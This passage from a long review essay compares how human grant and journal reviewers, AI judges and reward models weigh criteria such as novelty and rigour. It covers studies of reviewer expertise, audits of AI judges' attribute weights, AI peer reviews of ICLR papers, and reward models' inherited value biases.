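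Distant evaluators' scores were higher and no more scattered. If these evaluators were simply less accurate, their scores should have been more scattered around the same average, or lower if they were cautious about work they didn't understand.

Boudreau and colleagues favour a third account, in which specialists notice more, and most of the extra things they notice are faults. A proposal's promise is usually easy to see, but it takes knowledge to see that a method won't work. The same account could explain the penalty for novelty, if evaluators misread unfamiliar ideas by applying what they know about familiar ones. The support for this account is mainly that it fits patterns the others do not, as nobody counted the faults each evaluator found.

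Even if it is correct, it concerns perception and not prioritization. Suppose evaluator A from the earlier example, who gave paper P 6.8, turns out to be a specialist in its topic:

| What closeness to the topic does | A's score for P |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Reveals a flaw, so rigour drops from 5 to 3 | 6.0 |
| Raises the weight on rigour from 0.4 to 0.6 | 6.2 |
| Makes A one point more severe on everything | 5.8 |

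All three changes lower the score. The analysis used one overall score for each pair, so it shows that expertise shifts scores but does not directly show that expertise changes criterion weights.

### Expertise in ordinary peer review

Specialists were also harsher in a less controlled setting. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers knew who the applicants were and rated their own expertise on each application. Those who rated themselves most expert scored applications about 0.84 points worse on a five-point scale than those who rated themselves least expert. But expertise explained little of the variation in scores. Accounting for it reduced the variation between applications and the remaining variation by less than 3% each.

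The organisers had chosen reviewers for their expertise, and 90% of reviewers rated their own knowledge in the top two of five levels, so the study contains hardly any real outsiders. Because most reviewers wrote only one or two reviews, we cannot tell whether knowledge makes people harsher or whether harsh people also rate their own knowledge highly. The randomized experiment avoided this problem.

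Expertise affected senior reviewers' scores less than junior reviewers' scores. Gallo and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may place more weight on an applicant's track record. This explanation is plausible, but they could not test it because they had no separate scores for each criterion.

Experts don't seem to share a single standard. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They predicted that reviewers picked for their knowledge of a subject would agree more than general panel members, but the experts disagreed slightly more. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers who consistently disagreed with their colleagues. Reviewers could still differ consistently in how much weight they give each quality, because those differences show only on applications that are strong on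 one quality and weak on another.

A journal can also add a reviewer with expertise in one criterion. Boudreau's review describes a 2007 trial by Cobo and colleagues at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical journal, which randomly assigned manuscripts to receive an extra statistical reviewer, a checklist for the reviewers, both, or neither. The statistical reviewer added about 5.5 points to how much manuscripts improved on a 36-item quality scale, on which the average submission scored 84.5. The checklist made almost no difference. In a 2025 trial by Rethlefsen and colleagues at three BMJ group journals, an additional review by a specialist in literature searching raised the rejection rate by 13.8 percentage points.

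So a specialist can change the outcome where a written reminder of the criteria does not. But both trials added a reviewer instead of replacing one, and any extra reviewer might have had some effect. Neither trial shows whether statisticians care more about statistics than other reviewers do or are just better at finding statistical errors.

### How reviewers weigh risks

*Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) reports an experiment that collected a score for each criterion. The participants were 605 people with experience of NIH-style grant review, about one in twenty of those contacted. Each read two summaries of a research proposal, 300 to 400 words long, like those a reviewer might present to a panel. One summary described a proposal with no weaknesses. The other included a randomly assigned risk in the methods, in the lead researcher's experience, or in both. The descriptions of the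 work's significance and innovation stayed the same.

When the risk lay with the researcher, 65% of participants gave the risky proposal a worse overall score. The share was 79% when the risk lay in the methods and 88% when it lay in both. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks influence scores more than strengths do. They varied the risks but not the strengths, so this comparison relies on how well each criterion score predicted the overall score.

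Those predictions changed with the proposal. For the flawless one, each point worse on innovation multiplied the odds of a worse overall score by 2.24. When the methods were risky, the multiplier was about 0.85, so a better innovation score no longer seemed to help. The methods score remained a strong predictor throughout. If reviewers applied fixed weights, innovation should have counted about as much in both cases, so the result looks more like Hug's alternative to the weighted sum, in which referees weigh the criteria afresh for each proposal.

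Everyone read the same description of the innovation, so these figures compare reviewers who perceived it differently, not proposals that differed in how innovative they were. Cai's study gives much cleaner estimates of weights because its invented test-takers had fixed criterion scores. Participants also showed a halo effect, marking down the research environment of the risky proposals even though its description had not changed.

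Gallo and Schmaling found that reviewers' personal tolerance for risk did not predict the overall scores they gave proposals. But they measured risk tolerance with a personality questionnaire on openness to experience, and a person who is open to new experiences can still distrust an untested laboratory method. Reviewers' descriptions of themselves as lenient or strict didn't predict their scores either.

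Participants who had served on more review panels in the previous three years gave somewhat worse overall scores, even after accounting for the scores they gave on each criterion. Serving on panels may make people stricter, or funders may prefer to invite strict people back.

Participants whose own research resembled the proposal were no harsher than the others. The fault-finding account would predict this result, even though it appears to contradict the studies of expertise. All participants read summaries that stated the weaknesses, and specialists had no full proposal in which to find more. If specialists were just more severe about familiar topics, they should have been harsher here too. The support is modest because participants rated the similarity themselves.

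Different judges can also reach different decisions while giving the criteria similar weight. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) compared a conventional panel with distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. The two processes chose different projects, but both sets of reviewers weighted the criteria in much the same way and consistently put originality first. Different funding decisions are therefore poor evidence of different priorities. The study doesn't rule out an effect of training, because applicants and panelists have probably had similar training.

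### Expertise as knowledge

A specialist's harsher score may be more accurate. Testing this requires some measure of how the research turned out. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, studied the outcomes of grants from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They used 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals, measured how closely each proposal's text matched the evaluator's publications, and classed the closest quarter of matches as expert evaluations. For the funded projects, they tracked publications, citations and public attention for at least five years. They corrected statistically for the lack of results from rejected proposals.

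Only experts' scores predicted these outcomes. When an expert placed a proposal one fifth lower in the ranking, it went on to produce about 20% fewer publications and 63% fewer citations. Eminent evaluators, who had published in *Science* or *Nature*, had somewhat more influence on funding decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than anyone else's.

Yet the experts made larger errors on average. Franzoni and colleagues measure error as the number of fifths between an evaluator's ranking of a proposal and the ranking of its results. An expert who puts a project in the top fifth is off by two if its results land in the middle fifth. Experts were more accurate than other evaluators when they gave poor scores but less accurate when they gave top scores, so they seem to have favored work in their own area that later disappointed.

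The experts may have overrated the importance of their field, favoured proposals that confirmed their expectations, or deliberately helped their own area. A preference for risky, novel projects doesn't appear to be the reason, because the experts didn't generally favour novel proposals. Part of the pattern may also arise because funded projects that experts had evaluated did worse on average. If a group of projects does badly for any reason, high scores for it will look too high and low scores will look about right. The experts may have caused the worse results by helping weak proposals get funded, or they may have been judging topics that attract less attention.

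Citation counts also favor popular topics, so an expert who values careful work on an unfashionable problem will look inaccurate when judged by them. Franzoni and colleagues acknowledge that experts and non-experts may weigh the prospective value of research differently, in which case some of these errors would be differences in how the two groups weight the criteria.

Li's study of the NIH, which found both better information and more bias, measured closeness differently, by whether committee members had cited the applicant's earlier work. Li judged quality by later articles with titles similar to the applications, so the study could include proposals that the NIH had rejected. According to Gallo and colleagues, using these connections raised the correlation between funding decisions and quality by 30%. Franzoni and colleagues report that the familiar committees were better at recognising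 strong proposals but no better at recognising weak ones, which is nearly the reverse of their own finding.

The studies don't even agree on whether closeness makes evaluators harsher:

| Study | Who judged | Applicant's name | Effect of being closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Individuals, assigned at random | Hidden | Lower scores |
| Gallo and colleagues | Individuals, chosen for expertise | Visible | Lower scores |
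| Franzoni and colleagues | Committee members, before they met | Visible | Higher scores |
| Li | Whole committees | Visible | More likely to fund |

Knowing the applicant's name can't be the whole explanation, because Gallo's reviewers knew it and were still harsher on work close to their own. Committees may explain the difference. Their members choose between proposals from several areas with limited money, so a generous score can help a member's own field, whereas Gallo's reviewers never met and mostly judged a single application. The measures of closeness may also capture different things, since citing someone's papers indicates respect for that person as well as knowledge of the topic. The evidence is not good enough to choose between these explanations, partly because only Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random.

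A second randomized test is under way or recently finished. Franzoni (2025) registered it in *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*. Every reviewer is competent to judge at least one proposal close to their own work and one further away, and is randomly assigned one kind or the other. Reviewers then predict the project's publications, citations and other results, and the main outcome is the size of their errors. The plan called for at least 490 evaluations. Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, said the trial would run until mid-March 2026 and invited other researchers to forecast its findings. No results appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

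The trial should show whether specialists predict better or receive proposals that are easier to predict. It won't show whether expertise changes how much weight reviewers give each criterion, because they forecast results instead of combining qualities into a verdict. Testing that would require giving the same people something like Cai's bar charts before and after long training. Such a test needs many comparisons, which researchers can more easily put to an AI judge.

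## What audits of AI judges show about their priorities

Cao and colleagues collected 182.7 million comparisons from 21 AI judges. In each, a judge was given a user's query and two responses, and had to pick the response with more of one attribute, such as clarity, humour or factual accuracy. The study used 87 attributes and 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets covering chatbot conversations, summaries and other tasks. The judges came from seven model families, including Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama, and had between 0.8 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

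The audited judges were finished models that their developers had trained in different ways. An audit can show whether the judges' priorities differ, but not where those priorities came from.

### Agreement about qualities, disagreement about winners

AI judges sometimes favour a response because of its position. To guard against this, Cao and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times. In separate calls, they asked which response was better overall. The two smallest judges chose the second response about 80% of the time, so the researchers left them out of most of the analysis.

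When two of the other 19 judges chose the same winner, they agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons. When they chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9%. (Including the two smallest judges lowers the second figure to 83.6%.) For example, eleven judges preferred one response about home workouts and eight preferred the other. All 19 found the majority's choice more specific, and all 18 who answered consistently about insight found the minority's choice more insightful. They seem to have agreed about each response's strengths but disagreed about which mattered more.

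The 85.9% figure overstates how alike the judges are. It covers only comparisons in which both judges answered consistently. For pairs on which they chose different winners, that was about 22% of comparisons. In their first answers across all pairs, the judges agreed about attributes no more often (76.5%) than about winners (76.7%). When the researchers counted a failure to pick either response as an answer and corrected for chance, the judges agreed less about attributes than about winners.

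Many of the attributes also overlap. Detail, depth, breadth, elaboration and verbosity all tend to favour the longer response, so two judges that can tell which response is longer will agree on several attributes. Across all 21 judges, two that chose different winners agreed on verbosity 92.5% of the time, but only 66.0% on the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% on factual accuracy, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce.

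Correctness is an important exception because it has a large influence on the judges' verdicts. Judges who chose the same winner agreed about correctness 91.9% of the time, so some disputes over winners probably come from different perceptions of which answer is right. A halo effect could also contribute, although the judges answered the two questions in separate calls.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern for safety. AI judges agreed fairly well on obvious features, such as whether a response refuses a request, and less well on vaguer criteria.

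Agreement among judges does not show that they are right, since they may all miss the same change in a text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to texts in four domains and showed them to seven judges. Some edits changed what a text claimed, while others changed only its register (how formal or casual it sounded). The judges scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to changes of content. They tended to notice when a claim became broader but not when it was asserted more strongly.

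Like AI judges, people can agree on how two responses differ but disagree on which is better, at least in selected cases. Cao and colleagues had seven human raters compare 21 pairs of responses that had divided the AI judges. The raters agreed with one another on 92.8% of the attribute comparisons but on only 57.6% of the winners. The researchers chose these pairs because the differences were easy to see, so we can't tell from this result how common such cases are.

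### Fitting the weights

To estimate what each judge prioritised, Cao and colleagues predicted its verdicts from its own attribute comparisons, using a logistic model:

Pr(judge chooses the first response) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge found more of a given attribute in the first response, −1 if it found more in the second, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. Each w is the judge's weight on that attribute, and b is any general tendency to choose the first response. The logistic function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

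Suppose a judge gives novelty a weight of 0.5, rigour a weight of 0.2 and everything else zero. If it compares paper P, which is more novel, with paper Q, which is more rigorous, the total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the judge has about a 57% chance of choosing P. If we swap the weights, that chance falls to about 43%.

The software adjusts the weights until the judge's actual verdicts are as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights keeps a few odd verdicts from producing extreme values. As with grammar and pronunciation in real speaking tests, the software can't always separate overlapping attributes such as detail and depth, so a judge's overall profile is more trustworthy than any single weight.

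Each judge's profile was stable. Cao and colleagues split the pairs in half, fitted each judge's weights on each half and compared the results. After a standard correction for using only half the data, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 would mean identical profiles. Profiles differed more between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609. In a simulation where all 19 judges had the same true weights, chance lowered the average correlation only to 0.944, so most of the difference between judges is real.

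The weights could have differed only because the judges read the responses differently. To check this, the researchers replaced every judge's attribute comparisons with the majority view of all 19 and refitted the weights. The average correlation between judges was then 0.575, slightly lower than before, and the model predicted verdicts almost as well (82.0% against 82.2%). This is the best evidence in the study that AI judges differ in what they prioritize as well as in what they perceive.

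With these shared comparisons, all 19 judges gave positive weight to correctness and to the quality of a response's strategy, but they differed in how they weighted other qualities. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Gemma-3-27B, from the previous generation, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The Mistral judge gave its largest positive weight to formatting. Five of the six Qwen judges gave theirs to calibration, meaning how well a response's confidence matches the evidence. For the sixth, calibration and correctness tied for the largest.

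Novelty and rigour, the qualities that separate P from Q, had almost the same influence. In the fits that used each judge's own comparisons, their average sizes were 0.603 and 0.602, on a scale where the average attribute has a size of 1. Correctness of the final answer had a size of 3.9. These sizes come from verdicts on chatbot responses and may not apply to research papers. The fits also attribute some of rigour's influence to related attributes, such as logical validity and the quality of justification.

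### How much the weights explain

Judges that weight attributes differently can still agree on most verdicts. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's fitted weights with those of one Qwen model, the accuracy of the predictions fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%. When they kept the weights and replaced the judge's attribute comparisons instead, it fell to 73.9%. They caution that the two replacements are not the same size, so the larger drop does not prove that attribute comparisons matter more than weights. Changing the weights should have only a small effect if, in most pairs, one response is better on every attribute.

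A stricter test used pairs of responses for which two judges gave consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. They may have weighted the attributes differently, but they may also have perceived the responses differently in ways the test didn't record. Each comparison records which response has more of an attribute, not how much more, so two judges who agree that one response is more novel may disagree about whether the difference is slight or vast. They may also disagree about attributes on which one of them gave no consistent answer. When the test required 40 shared attributes instead of 20, the judges chose different winners only 7.5% of the time. Raising the requirement also changed which pairs qualified, so the drop doesn't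 show exactly how much of the original disagreement was due to missing information.

The linear model also averages weights that change from query to query. If a judge rewards empathy in a conversation about grief but not in a coding question, the model would give empathy a middling weight, which is too low for the first case and too high for the second.

### Changing a judge's priorities

If a judge perceives responses well but has the wrong priorities, it should be possible to keep its perceptions and change only the weight it gives each quality, which Cao and colleagues call reweighting. Each dataset had reference labels for the better response, set by people, other AI models or a benchmark's rules. The researchers fitted new weights to these labels on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges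 improved.

Part of the gain came from RM-Bench, an unusual dataset. The researchers' sample from it consistently paired a plain good response with a longer, more heavily formatted bad one, so a judge can do very well on it just by learning to penalise length. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

The researchers compared reweighting with two alternatives on four judges. One was fine-tuning, using a method called LoRA that trains a small number of added parameters. The other was rubric prompting, in which they told the judge to consider the six attributes with the largest weights for that dataset. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels:

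| Method | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per dataset | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per dataset | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric naming six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
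| Reweighting the same six | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

Reweighting did better than fine-tuning when labels were scarce. A few examples give little evidence of whether a judge's errors come from its perceptions or its priorities, which is a problem for fine-tuning, while reweighting has only 87 numbers to learn. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four judges, perhaps because it can improve a judge's perception or teach it rules that a fixed weighted sum can't express. Cao and colleagues ran each fine-tuning condition only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

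A practical drawback of reweighting, not shown in the table, is the number of calls it requires. The judge must compare each pair on every attribute in both orders, which takes 174 calls per pair with 87 attributes and 12 with six.

A rubric changes verdicts without directly setting the weights. It names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how to weigh them, so evaluators A and B could both follow a rubric that lists novelty and rigour and still disagree about P and Q. With Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric improved agreement with the labels by about three points but moved the fitted weights slightly further from the target weights. The other three judges' weights moved closer to the target. For all four judges, the original attribute comparisons predicted verdicts less well once the judge had a rubric, so the rubric may have changed how the judges read the responses or made how they combined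 qualities less like a weighted sum.

Reweighting also requires someone to choose the reference labels, which can reflect opposite priorities in different datasets. The preferred response was the more verbose one 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. A judge that learned its weights from one dataset would do badly on the other.

### AI reviews of scientific papers

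Research papers are a harder test of an AI judge's priorities than chatbot responses, and developers have begun to build AI systems that review them. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, describes overly positive and generic feedback as a common failing of models given only a simple prompt. Some developers have responded by fine-tuning models on real reviews. One system, CycleResearcher, uses an AI reviewer's scores as the reward for training another model to write papers, so the reviewer's priorities could affect those papers.

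Most of the evidence about AI reviewers comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, February 2025) compared human reviews of 676 rejected submissions from 2021 to 2024 with reviews by eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families. Another model labelled every strength and weakness by target, such as the method or the experiments, and by aspect, such as novelty, clarity or validity (whether the work is sound, complete and rigorous).

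The models concentrated on validity. They often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticised it, whereas human reviewers did both. Shin and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if the model and the humans raise a type of weakness on exactly the same papers and 0 if they never raise it on the same paper. For the three models whose scores they highlight, F1 was between 0.01 and 0.12 for weaknesses in novelty and 0.95 for weaknesses in validity.

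The second number is less impressive than it looks, because if human reviewers criticise the validity of about nine papers in ten, a program that criticised every paper's validity without reading any of them would also score about 0.95. The gap on novelty is harder to dismiss, since all eight models shared it. But the study included only rejected papers, and it took the weaknesses identified by humans from the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer explains the decision. Lack of novelty is a common reason to reject a paper, so these choices probably made human reviewers look more concerned with novelty than they are in general.

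The models' overall verdicts were also lenient. The conference had rejected every paper in the sample, but the strictest model, GPT-4o, recommended rejecting only 28% of them.

### Does the neglect of novelty persist?

*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using the dataset that Shin and colleagues had released. It measured how far each model's distribution of criticisms across aspects such as novelty, validity and clarity diverged from that of human reviewers. A divergence of zero would mean that the model divided its criticisms among the aspects in the same proportions as the humans did.

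| Model | Divergence from human reviewers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.090 |

Human reviewers still criticised novelty more heavily than the AI reviewers did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to the human pattern, but GPT-5.1 was further from it than GPT-4o mini, a much older and weaker model, so greater capability alone does not close the gap. The newer models may also have had an advantage, since the human reviews had been public for years and could have been in their training data.

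The system built around the model made as much difference as the model itself. Teo and colleagues tested three earlier reviewing systems, all built on versions of GPT, and their divergences ranged from 0.056 to 0.432. Some give one model a detailed review form, and others have several models play different roles.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, which were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The submissions formed three equal groups matched by topic: those accepted as talks ("orals"), those accepted as posters, and those rejected. The models had no web access and received the same instructions, which mentioned novel findings, rigour, clarity and significance.

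The researchers then grouped all the weaknesses, human and AI, into 14 themes by similarity of wording. Both humans and models raised the two themes that concerned limited novelty. But the models asked more often for comparisons with baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat, while humans complained more often about computing costs. The themes overlap somewhat. One of them combines limited novelty with a failure to compare the work with closely related methods, so a request for a missing comparison may sometimes be a complaint about novelty.

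All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none distinguished orals from posters:

| Reviewer | Median, rejected | Median, poster | Median, oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Gemini's higher scores mean it was more lenient, but not necessarily that it weighted the criteria differently. The comparison between orals and posters also favours the humans, because the conference had used their scores to help decide which papers became orals. In addition, each model gave a single score on a scale that goes up in steps of two, while averaging several human scores allows finer distinctions.

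*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) used a much larger sample and a smaller model. It compared human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 with reviews by Gemma3-27B. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses that humans raised for a paper were what the researchers call high-order, meaning they concerned the paper's ideas, contribution, significance or awareness of its own limits. For Gemma the share was 37.9%, and more of its criticisms were about procedure. This category is broader than novelty, but the result is consistent with the 2025 study.

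They also tried an expert prompt on 600 of the papers, which told Gemma to pay more attention to qualities such as importance and theoretical contribution. The share of high-order weaknesses rose from 37.7% to 40.6%, about two fifths of the way to the human figure of 44.6% for those papers. The form of the criticism changed much more. On a five-point scale of how fully a reviewer argues each criticism, Gemma's score rose from 1.77 to 2.96, while the humans scored 1.58. As with the rubrics, asking for certain priorities did not reliably produce them, and the largest change was in how expert the reviews sounded.

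Gemma also labelled the criticisms in the main analysis, and it agreed with a human auditor only 78% of the time on whether a weakness was high-order. Qwen3-32B agreed with the auditor more often, and most of the main differences remained when the researchers used it to write or label the reviews.

The finding from February 2025 therefore holds only in a weaker form. AI reviewers still tend to criticise novelty less than humans do, but the claim that they generally neglect it is no longer accurate. The size of the gap depends on the model and the system around it, and may have changed again because developers have released newer models since these tests.

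These studies counted how often reviewers mentioned novelty, as Guetzkow and colleagues did with panelists. None measured its criterion weight, which is how much it affects the overall score. A model might also leave novelty out of its criticisms because it doesn't know the earlier work that makes a paper unoriginal, which would be a failure of perception. *NovBench* (2026), a test of how well models assess novelty, suggests this is part of the problem. The models it examined could identify a paper's main contribution but often missed some of its other new elements and exaggerated the positive ones. A version of Cai's test with fixed scores for novelty and rigour could measure the weight.

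### Why the judges differ

The Qwen judges' shared emphasis on calibration may come from their training, but it is hard to tell which part. They come from one developer, which may have used similar text, fine-tuning and preference data for all of them, and any of these could be responsible. The two Gemma judges differ in size, generation and training, so the causes of their different priorities are equally hard to identify. The same problem arises with *NovBench*, where general-purpose models were too lenient about novelty and models fine-tuned on peer reviews were more critical, sometimes criticizing faults that weren't there. Fine-tuning seems to explain the difference, but comparing finished models can't rule out the effects of other differences between them.

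A judge's prompt can also affect which qualities it appears to prioritize. The Mistral judge, which gave formatting the most weight, had an additional default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) when it made its overall choices. That weight may have come from the model, the prompt or both. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A judge's preference for responses from its own model family could also look like a preference for the qualities those responses have.

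Human reviews are an unreliable standard for deciding which AI judge is right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), an audit of essays from the Thai bar examination, includes an answer that one examiner gave 1 mark and the other two gave 7 and 8. Three AI judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. Two of the three examiners read the question the same way, so the average human mark favors their reading. A developer who picks the AI judge that best matches this average will reject any judge that follows the minority's reading, even if that reading is right. The stronger models in the study did not move toward the minority's reading either.

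AI may also have written parts of the human reviews at ICLR. Yang, Thelwall and He cite estimates that language models had substantially modified many reviews at ICLR 2024 and similar conferences. If the practice has continued, the recent studies have compared AI reviews with a mixture of human and AI writing, which would make AI and human reviews look more alike than they are.

To find out which part of training gives a judge its priorities, researchers need to compare judges that differ in only one part. They can build these by training reward models from different base models on the same preference data. This approach has already shown that reward models inherit some of their values from their base models.

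## Experiments that trace a judge's preferences to its training

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on two families of base model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They looked for differences between ten existing reward models, traced those differences to the base models, and then trained their own reward models to see whether the differences persisted under identical training.

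### The best thing in one word

A reward model will score any answer, however odd, so researchers can test it on far more answers than people would ever write. In one method, they give the model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary (a token is a unit of text, often a whole word) as the answer. The scores rank every token from best answer to worst. In the 2025 study that introduced the method, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

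For the larger comparison, Christian and colleagues took ten reward models from the public leaderboard RewardBench, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They sorted the answers with a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated. It lists words of agency (the pursuit of individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and words of communion (relationships with others, as in "love" or "family").

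The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, as expected if the rankings reflect something like values and not just a preference for certain words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models put communion first, with an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in each model's top ten answers. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

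A second dictionary, of moral words, gave less consistent results. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher for both questions, which is hard to interpret as a value.

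### Back to the base models

The ten reward models came from several developers and had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, so this comparison has the same weakness as the audits of finished judges. If the base models caused the differences, they should show the same differences before reward-model training.

Christian and colleagues put the 54 questions to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by the probability each model gave them as the next token. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. These results held for both the versions tuned to follow instructions and the versions that had only been pretrained.

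The researchers also expressed the difference between the two base models as a reward. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, a penalty usually keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

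reward = (1/β) × log(new probability ÷ old probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a question, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula works for any two models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues call this an implicit reward.

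In practice, this formula gives huge rewards to junk. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6. The log ratio is 1.8. If some meaningless fragment has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama, its log ratio is 9.2, though neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

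score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the old probability and q the new one. "Freedom" now scores 0.63 and the fragment less than a ten-millionth. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The score picked out all ten.

The researchers ranked 85,517 tokens by the score for turning Gemma into Llama. "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark for bold text. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

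The match between base models and reward models is good evidence that the preference came from the base model, but it doesn't show which part of pretraining produced it. Llama and Gemma differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and Christian and colleagues did not vary these separately.

### The same preference data on different base models

The strongest evidence comes from the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference pairs with the same settings, so any difference between the resulting reward models had to come from the starting model or from chance. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

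When the two reward models were trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between them was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first few saved copies and settled about a third of the way through training, but never closed. The models moved toward each other, as the Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision" and "accuracy".

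They then varied the amount of data, using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. They estimate that mitigating the gap takes about 100,000 pairs or more.

That estimate applies to two base models and two kinds of value. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B, favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. With the Skywork data, its distance from the others didn't narrow at all, and a gap remained after more than 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Llama- and Gemma-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. But that group's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text and may also have preserved its preferences, so ordinary training on that many pairs might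 still close the gap.

Christian and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, the limited form of fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues used on judges. LoRA may leave more of the base model intact than full training would. Meta and Google had also already instruction-tuned the starting models, so some of what the trained models inherited may have come from that tuning, although the same tendency was visible after pretraining alone.

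### Swapping the fine-tuning data

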